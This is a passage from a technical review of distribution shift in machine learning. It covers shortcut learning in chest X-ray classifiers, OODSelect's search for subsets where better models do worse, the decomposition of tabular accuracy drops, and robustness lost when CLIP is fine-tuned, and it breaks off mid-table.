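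Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions to test models on something new, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. They tested 58 models on a simplified 16-class task. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off near the top, while scores on the new distortions still varied widely. Among nine models pretrained on the same web collection, the standard deviation of scores on the new distortions was about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other OOD test sets. Part of this spread comes from the test design, because the researchers tuned the distortions to range from almost no difficulty to chance-level accuracy. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

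*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes models that answer questions about pictures as fairly robust to many common corruptions, probably because of their training data, but more affected by noise, blur and snow. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites MMRobust-Bench, a benchmark of 14 corruptions on which these models' accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

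## Chest X-rays: an overall trend that hides failing subsets

A chest X-ray from another hospital can differ from the training images in ways that nobody planned or recorded. Even so, across many X-ray models, accuracy at a new hospital rises with ID accuracy. But on a large subset of that hospital's X-rays, the models with higher ID accuracy are less accurate.

### Hospital marks and chest tubes

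Neural networks can learn to recognise where an X-ray comes from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained to identify the source was correct for more than 99.9% of the test images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But covering the tokens would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

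Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps predict pneumonia, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had that label but only 1.2% of NIH's. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, has an AUROC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined test set. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on that set but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It scored 0.733 within NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai, about the same as networks trained on just one of the hospitals, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart.

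To test this directly, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% had pneumonia in every set, and only the split between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
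| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The higher a network's internal score, the lower its Indiana score. In the last row, predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would score about 0.76. The trend is less certain than it looks, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, which gives its scores margins of error of roughly 0.09, and because the internal scores come from five different tests, each with the same split as that network's training data.

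Chest tubes are a different kind of shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube to drain air from the chest. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that most X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show such a tube, and that performance on the cases without one was far worse than the overall result suggested. These untreated patients most need the diagnosis.

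*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced a performance gap between male and female patients to the same shortcut. Pneumothorax classifiers performed significantly differently on the two sexes, and tubes were more common in one sex than the other. After the researchers balanced the data by tube presence, the performance gap was no longer significant.

A metal token is of little use to a model at a hospital with different tokens, but a chest tube, which is used to treat a collapsed lung, indicates the condition at almost any hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on a cue like the tube may generalise well and still have little clinical value. Its accuracy at a new hospital can rise even as it misses more of the untreated patients.

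### A rising total with a falling part

Suppose 70% of the cases at a new hospital are typical and 30% are atypical:

| | Typical cases (70%) | Atypical cases (30%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 64% |
| Model B | 85% | 40% | 71.5% |

If model B also has the higher ID accuracy, the overall scores fit the accuracy-on-the-line pattern, even though model B is 10 points less accurate on the atypical cases. Model B would do worse overall only if atypical cases made up more than 60% of the total.

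The arithmetic is the same as for the majority and minority groups in the bird photographs. The researchers knew which group each photograph belonged to, but a hospital may have no record of what makes some of its cases atypical.

### Searching without group labels

Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect, a method that looks for such cases using only the models' right and wrong answers. This small example has three models and six OOD images, with 1 for a correct answer:

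| Model | ID accuracy | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| B | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

Over all six images, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. On images 5 and 6 alone, it falls from 100% to 50% to 0%. With tens of thousands of images, there are far too many subsets to try each one, so the method works as follows:

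1. Train many different models on the ID data, measure their ID accuracy and record their answers on the OOD images in a matrix Z. Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i is right on image j, and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose a subset size S and give each image a selection value sⱼ, which is 1 if the image is in the subset and 0 if not. Model i's accuracy on the subset is then Σⱼ sⱼZᵢⱼ / S.
3. Let the selection values vary continuously between 0 and 1, and adjust them by gradient descent to minimise

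   corr(ID accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

4. Compute the correlation on the chosen images for models that played no part in choosing them.

The correlation in step 3 is the Pearson correlation between probit-scaled accuracies. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to tune it and 20% to compute the reported correlations.

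### Results on X-rays and other data

The chest X-ray experiment used 1,800 models trained on four public collections to tell images with any abnormal finding from images with none. The out-of-distribution images came from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR, from a single institution. Across the models, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 when out-of-distribution accuracy was measured on all 71,433 images, but −0.60 when it was measured on a selected 55,000 of them (77%).

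A longer list of results in the same paper gives −0.46 for that subset size, so the exact figure is uncertain. The reversal holds either way, because the list also gives correlations of −0.83 for 50,000 images and −0.99 for 30,000. At 60,000 images, the correlation was close to zero.

All figures in the next table come from that list. For each data set, the table shows the largest tested subset with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower. It also includes a smaller subset for site 46 of Terra Incognita.

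| OOD data | Pearson, all | Subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, site 46 | 0.89 | 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 | −0.22 |
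| Terra Incognita, site 46 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS, photographs from LabelMe | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

VLCS and PACS are object-recognition sets. VLCS combines four photo collections, and PACS shows the same kinds of object in four artistic styles.

Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions also hold for Spearman correlations. This is true for the X-rays and the comments, but the Spearman correlation is positive for hospital 5 and the sketches. A few unusual models probably produce the negative Pearson correlation in those two cases, and most pairs of models rank in the same order in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a subset as small as the PACS one may not be informative.

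MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. Those models ranked below other models on that group as a whole, perhaps by a small margin, so the 75% is not the share of patients they misdiagnosed.

A correlation measures how closely the models follow a trend, not how steep the trend is. Suppose every model is right on 9,000 images in a subset of 10,000, and models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on the other 1,000. If accuracy on those 1,000 falls from 30% to 20%, accuracy on the whole subset falls only from 93% to 92%, but the correlation can still be close to −1. The search can therefore enlarge a subset by adding images on which the models hardly differ.

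### Will a search always find something?

The main objection to OODSelect is that it searches for images on which better models do worse, so finding them is unsurprising. Salaudeen and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran several checks.

Testing on separate models is the best safeguard against images that looked like reversals only by chance, because a chance pattern would not recur in new models. The X-ray images were selected using about 1,080 models, and the result held for about 360 others, so luck in the choice of models is an unlikely explanation.

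However, a ResNet-50 in one set and a ResNet-152 in the other may share faults. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test, keeping entire architecture families within one of the two sets. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusion stayed the same. Their example is the X-ray task, where the reversal was already strongest, so this check provides less evidence about the weaker cases.

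Randomly chosen subsets mostly kept roughly the same positive correlation as the full data, so smaller sample size alone does not explain why the correlation fails in the subsets OODSelect finds. Subsets of the images least like the training data, as measured by CLIP's features, often showed positive correlations too. Unfamiliar appearance alone is evidently not enough to identify the images OODSelect selects.

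The comparison with the hardest images is less convincing. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the correlation is usually near zero on the images most models get wrong, and they conclude that OODSelect finds something other than difficulty or wrong labels. The correlation is exactly 0.00 for the 1,000 hardest X-rays, probably because every model gets all of them wrong and there is no variation to correlate, but it is −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest. At hospital 5, the 5,000 hardest patches give −0.44 and OODSelect's 5,000 give −0.43, so OODSelect did no better there than taking the hardest patches.

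Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than random subsets would. The overlap shows that the search is stable, but not that the images have anything medical in common, because every search used the same models' answers and had the same goal.

None of these checks uses held-out images. Salaudeen and colleagues choose a set of X-rays and then report the correlation on those same X-rays, although with new models, so the result is shown only for those images and that population of models. Showing that a recognisable kind of patient is at risk would require a rule that picks out similar X-rays from their content or the patient's record, and a test of that rule on new patients.

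Searching held-out ID images would also show how large a subset with falling accuracy can be without any shift. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of pooling, and in another version that it "is often" one. The evidence better supports "can be".

### An earlier reversal in small photographs

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, had already built a reversed test set by plotting, for each image, the chance that a network classifies it correctly against the network's overall accuracy. For many images the chance rises with overall accuracy, but for some it falls. In one example, weaker networks label an image "Dalmatian", while stronger ones also detect a football in it and become less likely to give that label.

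Such images also occur in ordinary ID test sets, including CIFAR-10's, so a subset on which better models do worse is not by itself evidence of a distribution shift.

Kaplun and colleagues built their test set, CIFAR-10-Neg, from the test images of CINIC-10. To remove wrong or ambiguous labels, they kept only the images that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and scored each remaining image by how much accuracy on it dropped as the networks improved. The test set consists of the 100 highest-scoring images in each of the ten classes.

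As CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. The same happened with DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them. CINIC-10 as a whole was one of Miller and colleagues' best examples of accuracy on the line, yet it contains a subset with a steep inverse trend.

The trend also depends on pretraining. For CLIP models and networks pretrained on ImageNet, in-distribution accuracy had a strong positive correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg. The CLIP result is partly due to how the dataset was built, since it keeps only images that a fully fine-tuned CLIP model classifies correctly. The ImageNet result is better evidence that the images are not inherently misleading, though selecting images with CLIP may favour other pretrained networks too.

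Salaudeen and colleagues found something similar with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. They used these models zero-shot, meaning without training them on the task. On the OODSelect images, even the weakest correlations with ID accuracy were positive:

| Data | Weakest correlation |
|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.62 |
| PACS | 0.78 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 |
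| Camelyon17 | 1.00 |

They caution against taking this as evidence that vision-language models are robust to spurious features. These models were not trained on the task's ID data, so both test sets may be equally unlike the data they were trained on. Or both may have been in the pretraining data, since many of these data sets are public. Either way, the comparison would not measure a shift away from the training data.

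### Wrong labels and different labels

Kaplun and colleagues removed mislabelled images because wrong labels produce an inverse correlation on their own. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labelled "finding", a better model is more likely to answer "no finding" and be marked wrong. Label errors in a tenth of a subset could give it a strong inverse correlation if the models hardly differ on the rest, as the earlier example of 10,000 images illustrates.

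This matters for chest X-rays because most public collections use software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports, and the software can misread negation and uncertainty. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists reviewed labels from MIMIC-CXR (the OOD collection here) and CheXpert (one of the four training collections) and disagreed with a substantial share.

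Labels can also differ between hospitals without being wrong. Zech and colleagues' software for Mount Sinai counted a disease as present when a report mentioned it as a possibility. This was more liberal than the practice at the other two sources and may have contributed to the 34.2% pneumonia rate. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) argues that poor transfer between X-ray collections comes from a shift in the labels, not the images.

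Under such a shift, a model with higher ID accuracy has learned the first hospitals' labelling practice more precisely, and may do worse wherever the new hospital's practice differs. This would be a change in how labels relate to inputs, which removing spurious features from the model would not correct. The positive correlations between ID and OOD accuracy among the vision-language models are slight evidence that wrong labels are not the whole explanation, since a better zero-shot model should also disagree with wrong labels more often. But these models may differ mainly in how readily they answer "finding", which could raise or lower both accuracies together.

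### Which patients are in the subset

Salaudeen and colleagues compared the selected X-rays with the full set to see whether the selection was medically meaningful. The share with no finding was almost the same, 39% against 38%, so a different balance of the two labels does not explain the reversal. The two sets differed significantly in sex, race, support devices and "pleural other", a category covering some conditions of the lining around the lungs. They also report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it).

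Support devices include chest tubes, so the difference in support devices may help explain the reversal, but the comparison does not show that tubes cause it. In a sample of 55,000, even small differences are statistically significant. The paper reports "pleural other" in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. Since 38% of the full set has no finding, almost every abnormal X-ray would need to have that label, so the percentages may refer to something narrower than all images.

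The other subsets are harder to interpret. At site 46, the selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones include centred bobcats in daylight. The researchers used language and vision models to describe the differences, but the results were inconsistent. One description of the VLCS subset was "x-ray or radiographic", although its classes are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The tissue slides had too little recorded information for the researchers to attempt an explanation.

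*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) discusses why such explanations are difficult. Comparing groups by age or sex cannot reveal a failure caused by an unrecorded property of the image. Another common approach clusters images by a network's internal features, but training encourages networks to discard the nuisance details that may be responsible. OODSelect avoids both problems by using only whether predictions are right or wrong, which is also why its selections come without explanations.

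A less flexible approach is to fix the groups before looking at the models' mistakes. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares performance by diagnosis and samples the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group. It finds that performance drops sharply on particular findings. The main result also holds on images in which a radiologist outlined each collapsed lung, so errors in automatically extracted labels are unlikely to explain it. A doctor can act on a failure on one diagnosis more easily than on an unexplained list of 55,000 X-rays, though such a failure is not the same as an inverse correlation across models.

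## Tabular data from another region: telling kinds of shift apart

A census record has a few named columns, such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. Suppose a model trained on Californian records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year does worse in Puerto Rico. Puerto Rico may have more of the kinds of people whose income is hard to predict, which would be a covariate shift. Or people with the same record may earn less there, which would be a change in the input-label relation.

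Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much each kind of shift contributes in five tabular data sets. Three come from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, and are used to predict income, recent moves and public health insurance. The other two are used to predict whether a road accident was severe and whether a taxi ride took more than half an hour. The study covers 169 source-target pairs, mostly US states, and more than 86,000 model configurations from 22 algorithms.

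### Where the line weakens

Liu and colleagues plotted target accuracy against source accuracy for seven of these pairs. The table also gives the accuracy lost by XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of decision trees, and the share of that loss that they attribute to a changed input-label relation:

| Task | Source and target | Accuracy lost | Share from changed relation | R squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
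| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.841 |
| Health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.749 |
| Taxi rides | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.511 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.379 |
| Recent moves | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.371 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.191 |
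| Accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.038 |

The trend is clearest where the relation hardly changes. However, the researchers created the shift in the first row artificially, by changing the proportions of people under and over 25. The first two rows also stay within one state, so some other effect of moving to a new place could be weakening the trend in the other five. Among those five, a larger share from the changed relation does not go with a lower R squared. The taxi data have the largest share and the highest R squared, and the accident data have the smallest share and the lowest R squared.

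A difference in label frequencies can change the ranking of models, as in the shift from California to Puerto Rico. About 41% of the Californians in the data earn more than $50,000, but only 11% of the Puerto Ricans do. A model that always predicts "no" would score about 59% in California and 89% in Puerto Rico. The tuned XGBoost model scores about 72% in Puerto Rico. Any setting that makes a model predict "no" more often can therefore lower its ID accuracy and raise its OOD accuracy.

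Among the pairs where XGBoost lost more than 8 points, the changed relation accounts for over half of the loss in 87% of cases (the paper's introduction gives 80%). In the accident data, however, different inputs account for most of the loss in 13 of the 18 pairs where a model trained in Florida or Minnesota lost more than 5 points. Large losses are not the norm. An income model trained in California lost more than 5 points in only 14 of 50 other places.

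*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the study, again found that changed relations were the most common kind of shift. It also found that methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examined 7,650 pairs and found that changed relations were also the most common kind of shift between places. Both papers reuse much of the same census data, so they provide only weak independent confirmation.

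### Splitting a drop into parts

The split comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate in the source P on people with record x, and R_Q(x) its error rate in the target Q on people with the same record. Comparing the two only makes sense for records that occur in both places. The method therefore uses an imaginary shared population S, in which the share of record x is proportional to

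p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the record's shares in the source and the target. A record that is common in both places has a large share in S, and one that is absent from either has none. The drop in accuracy is then a sum of three terms, where E_S is an average over the people in S, and E_P and E_Q are averages over the source and the target:

drop = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

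Only the relation changes in the middle term. The first and last terms add up to the part due to different inputs, because only the mix of people changes in them.

For example, suppose a model predicts income for two groups of people:

| Group | Share in source | Share in target | Share in S | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 75% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
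| Farm workers | 25% | 75% | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The overall error is 12.5% in the source and 27.5% in the target, so accuracy drops by 15 points. Moving from the source population to S raises the error to 15%. Switching to the target's error rates while staying on S raises it to 25%, and moving from S to the target population raises it to 27.5%. The changed relation therefore accounts for 10 of the 15 points and the different mix of people for 5.

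Real records have too many combinations of values to count in this way. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to tell source records from target records, and give more weight to records that it can't easily assign to either group. To test the method on a shift with a known cause, they trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under, then applied it to the general population. The method correctly attributed 17.2 points of the drop in performance to people unlike those in the training data, and almost none to a change in how employment relates to the other variables.

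### When a column is missing

A missing column can produce a large middle term even when the world works the same way in the source and the target. Suppose that in both places, graduates who speak fluent English have a 60% chance of earning more than $50,000, and other graduates have a 20% chance. In the source 90% of graduates are fluent, and in the target 20% are. If the records have no language column, a graduate's chance appears to fall from 56% to 28%, and the best prediction changes from "yes" to "no". This would appear in the split as a changed relation. With a language column, the relation would be the same in both places and only the mix of people would differ.

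Cai and colleagues created such a case by leaving education out of an employment model trained in West Virginia. Its accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Their method attributed most of the drop to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

Liu and colleagues found a similar case in the real shift from California to Puerto Rico, where adding a column for English proficiency reduced the drop from 10.3 to 2.1 points. A related search had narrowed the problem to groups such as graduates in business and education jobs, but the researchers thought of using language because of what they knew about Puerto Rico. The same column did not help significantly in South Dakota, so which column is missing depends on the target. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*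 (2026), which estimates averages in one state using data from another, uses the same kind of income data as a stress test because it is unclear beforehand which model of the shift fits.

The split also depends on how one describes the input. Cai and colleagues applied it to the FMoW satellite images, using each network's internal features in place of columns. For an ERM network, the part due to a changed relation was practically zero, which is consistent with the near-perfect line that Miller and colleagues found on these images. For a network trained to make its features look alike in both data sets, the changed relation accounted for about 5 of the 7 points lost on the same images.

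Opposite changes can also cancel out. In the office and farm worker example, if the error rate rose by 10 points in one group and fell by 10 in the other, the middle term would be zero even though the relation had changed in both groups. The split also describes only one model at a time, whereas the line depends on whether the shift hurts some models more than others.

### A line drawn across many tasks

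In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about tabular data. They tested 19 types of model on 15 tasks and found a linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81.

This figure pools all the tasks. If some tasks are easier than others in both the source and the target, pooling can produce a high correlation even when a model's rank within a task in the source doesn't predict its rank in the target. Gardner and colleagues also found that ID accuracy and the change in label frequencies together explain 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. But the change in label frequencies is the same for every model on a task, so it helps predict how much accuracy models lose on that task without helping to choose between them.

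Their regional shifts are also milder. The best tuned tree model lost 1.25 points on their income task, compared with 10.3 between California and Puerto Rico.

### More columns, same validation accuracy

Extra columns can also cause problems. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained models to predict income on Californian census records from 2024 and tested them on Texan records from the same year. They combined the columns of five census tasks and gave each category, such as an occupation, its own yes-or-no column. This produced 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the standard income task.

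Their models were logistic regressions, which add up weighted columns to get a score. A penalty on the weights' absolute values set many weights to exactly zero, and relaxing it let the model use more columns. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, for some of the 17 penalty strengths they tried:

| Columns used | California, validation | Texas |
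|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Both accuracies rise until the model uses about 101 or 102 columns, after which accuracy in Texas falls by 9.5 points. In Aaronson and colleagues' figures, validation accuracy levels off at about 87.7% and falls slightly at the end, although they describe it as rising throughout.

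The pattern is therefore closer to a vertical line than to an inverse correlation. The model with the highest validation accuracy, which uses about 449 columns, is only 0.6 points less accurate in Texas than the best model there. The greater risk is that someone selecting on validation accuracy could pick the model with 702 columns. It is only 0.1 points behind in California, less than the variation between seeds, but 9 points worse in Texas.

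Aaronson and colleagues found that the models with more columns used some columns whose values differed more between the two states. This is consistent with a theorem in the same paper, which says that a model that fits the training data will also fit data from a second distribution if the two distributions agree on the columns that the model and the true rule use. But they compared the columns one at a time and present the result only as an association.

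The encoding of the categories may also have contributed. A category that occurred only in California became a column that was zero for every Texan. Suppose each Californian has a 1 in exactly one of 50 such columns. A model can then add the same amount to all 50 weights and subtract it from its constant term. No Californian's score changes, but every Texan's score falls. A penalty on the weights discourages this, but has little effect if it is weak.

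### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Images have no named columns to compare. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measure shifts in images along two axes, using features that do not determine the label. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two data sets, such as a drawing style that is absent from training. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but have a different link to the label. For a feature value z and label y:

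diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values found in only one data set

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values found in both

Each measure lies between 0 and 1. Suppose half the digits in each data set are red, and colour matches the label on 90% of the training pictures but 10% of the test pictures. For each colour, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.8. These changes add up to 1.6, and the correlation shift is half of that, 0.8. Both colours appear in both data sets, so the diversity shift is zero.

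To estimate the two shifts on real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to guess which data set an image and its label came from. They then estimate how often each combination of the network's internal features occurs in each data set, and apply the formulas. On coloured digits like those in the example, the method gave a correlation shift of 0.67, somewhat below the calculated value. These are some of their results for standard benchmarks:

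| Benchmark | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The estimate for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum and has an error margin of 0.80, so it is hardly usable as a measurement.

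One cannot tell from a benchmark's position on these axes whether OOD accuracy tracks ID accuracy. ImageNet-V2 has almost as much correlation shift as the coloured digits, yet models' ID and OOD accuracies on it fall almost exactly on a line. Ye and colleagues intended the axes mainly as a guide to choosing a training method. None of the 15 alternatives to ERM they tested ranked above it both on benchmarks dominated by diversity shift and on those dominated by correlation shift.

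*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) connects these axes to the kinds of shift in tabular data. It describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable associated with both the features and the label, like the missing language column. The match is imperfect because Ye and colleagues assume that a fixed rule assigns the labels in both data sets. Census records without a language column violate this assumption, since two people with identical records can have different labels.

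The distinction matters for the coloured digits, where the two accuracies moved in opposite directions with 25% label noise but together without it. With the noise, a red 7 has the label 1 about 94% of the time in the pooled training data but only 25% of the time in the test data, so the relation between image and label changes even for a model that uses both shape and colour. Without the noise, a 7 always has the label 1, and only the relation between colour and label changes.

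## Fine-tuning pretrained models: higher task accuracy, lower robustness

The census models lost accuracy in a new region because the region differed from the training data. How a team adapts a pretrained model to a task can also weaken the link between ID and OOD accuracy.

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, is the usual example. It has an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on web images with captions, so that an image and its own caption get similar lists. A team that wants to classify ImageNet photographs can use CLIP in three ways:

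- In zero-shot use, the team writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the one most similar to the image. CLIP gets no training on ImageNet.
- In linear probing, the team freezes the image network and trains only a last layer on its features.
- In full fine-tuning, the team trains all the weights of the image network and the last layer on ImageNet.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, compared all three. The last column averages results on four OOD test sets: artistic renditions, sketches, objects in varied settings, and photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.

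| Use of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the close replica | Four other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 74.2% |
| Linear probing | 85.2% | 75.8% | 71.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 76.8% | 66.6% |

Accuracy on the replica rises with ImageNet accuracy, but full fine-tuning lowers accuracy on the other four sets by 7.6 points compared with zero-shot use.

Training settings can have the same effect. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, raising the learning rate (the size of each weight update) from very small to moderate improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8. Two of the learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart. Someone choosing between them by ImageNet accuracy alone would have little reason to prefer the more robust model.

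### What counts as in-distribution

Zero-shot CLIP has never trained on ImageNet, so Wortsman and colleagues avoid calling ImageNet "in-distribution" for it. Miller and colleagues use the term for the source of the task's training data, whatever the model saw in pretraining. Under that convention, sketches are OOD for a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, even though its pretraining data probably included many. A fall in OOD accuracy after fine-tuning can therefore mean the model has lost something it learned in pretraining.

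To test how much training on the ID data matters, Miller and colleagues evaluated ImageNet networks zero-shot on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes also occur in ImageNet, and on its replica CIFAR-10.2. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, these networks fell on a separate line from networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a smaller drop on the replica at the same CIFAR-10 accuracy. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the ID data. The ImageNet networks were still less accurate on the replica, so it is probably also somewhat harder.

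Once fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, ImageNet networks had higher ID and OOD accuracy than networks without pretraining, but the two accuracies followed the same linear trend in both groups. The same was true of pretrained networks on the satellite images. ID accuracy therefore remained a good guide to the best model in both cases.

### Robustness that fades during training

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy after every epoch. Some networks were pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet; others were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then declined. It vanished on the close replicas of both data sets, but some remained on ObjectNet and the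 artistic renditions. Networks trained from random weights had little effective robustness at any point.

Both accuracies kept rising during this decline, so the networks lost their advantage over ordinary models without getting worse. The same thing happens to CLIP on ImageNet-V2. Andreassen and colleagues fitted this line to ordinary ImageNet models:

logit(ImageNet-V2 accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

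Here logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)), which has nearly the same effect as probit scaling. For the CLIP results in the table, the line predicts replica accuracies of 64.7% for zero-shot use, 75.5% for linear probing and 76.9% for full fine-tuning. Effective robustness therefore falls from 5.8 points to 0.3 and then to −0.1, although accuracy on the replica rises each time.

Larger and more varied pretraining data raised peak robustness. At its peak, the best network correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet images that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong, which suggests that it used different features from theirs.

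Andreassen and colleagues could not preserve pretrained models' effective robustness through fine-tuning. In one attempt, they mixed ImageNet images into the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning data so that the network would not forget its pretraining. At the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, its ImageNet accuracy was 63%, compared with 39% without the mixing. But it kept no more effective robustness, so remembering the pretraining task is evidently not enough to preserve it.

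### Full fine-tuning against linear probing

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on ten shifts, starting from CLIP and other pretrained networks. They chose all settings by ID accuracy. These are some of their results:

| Task data and shifted data | ID, full | ID, probing | OOD, full | OOD, probing |
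|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to its replica CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3% | 91.8% | 92.3% | 82.7% |
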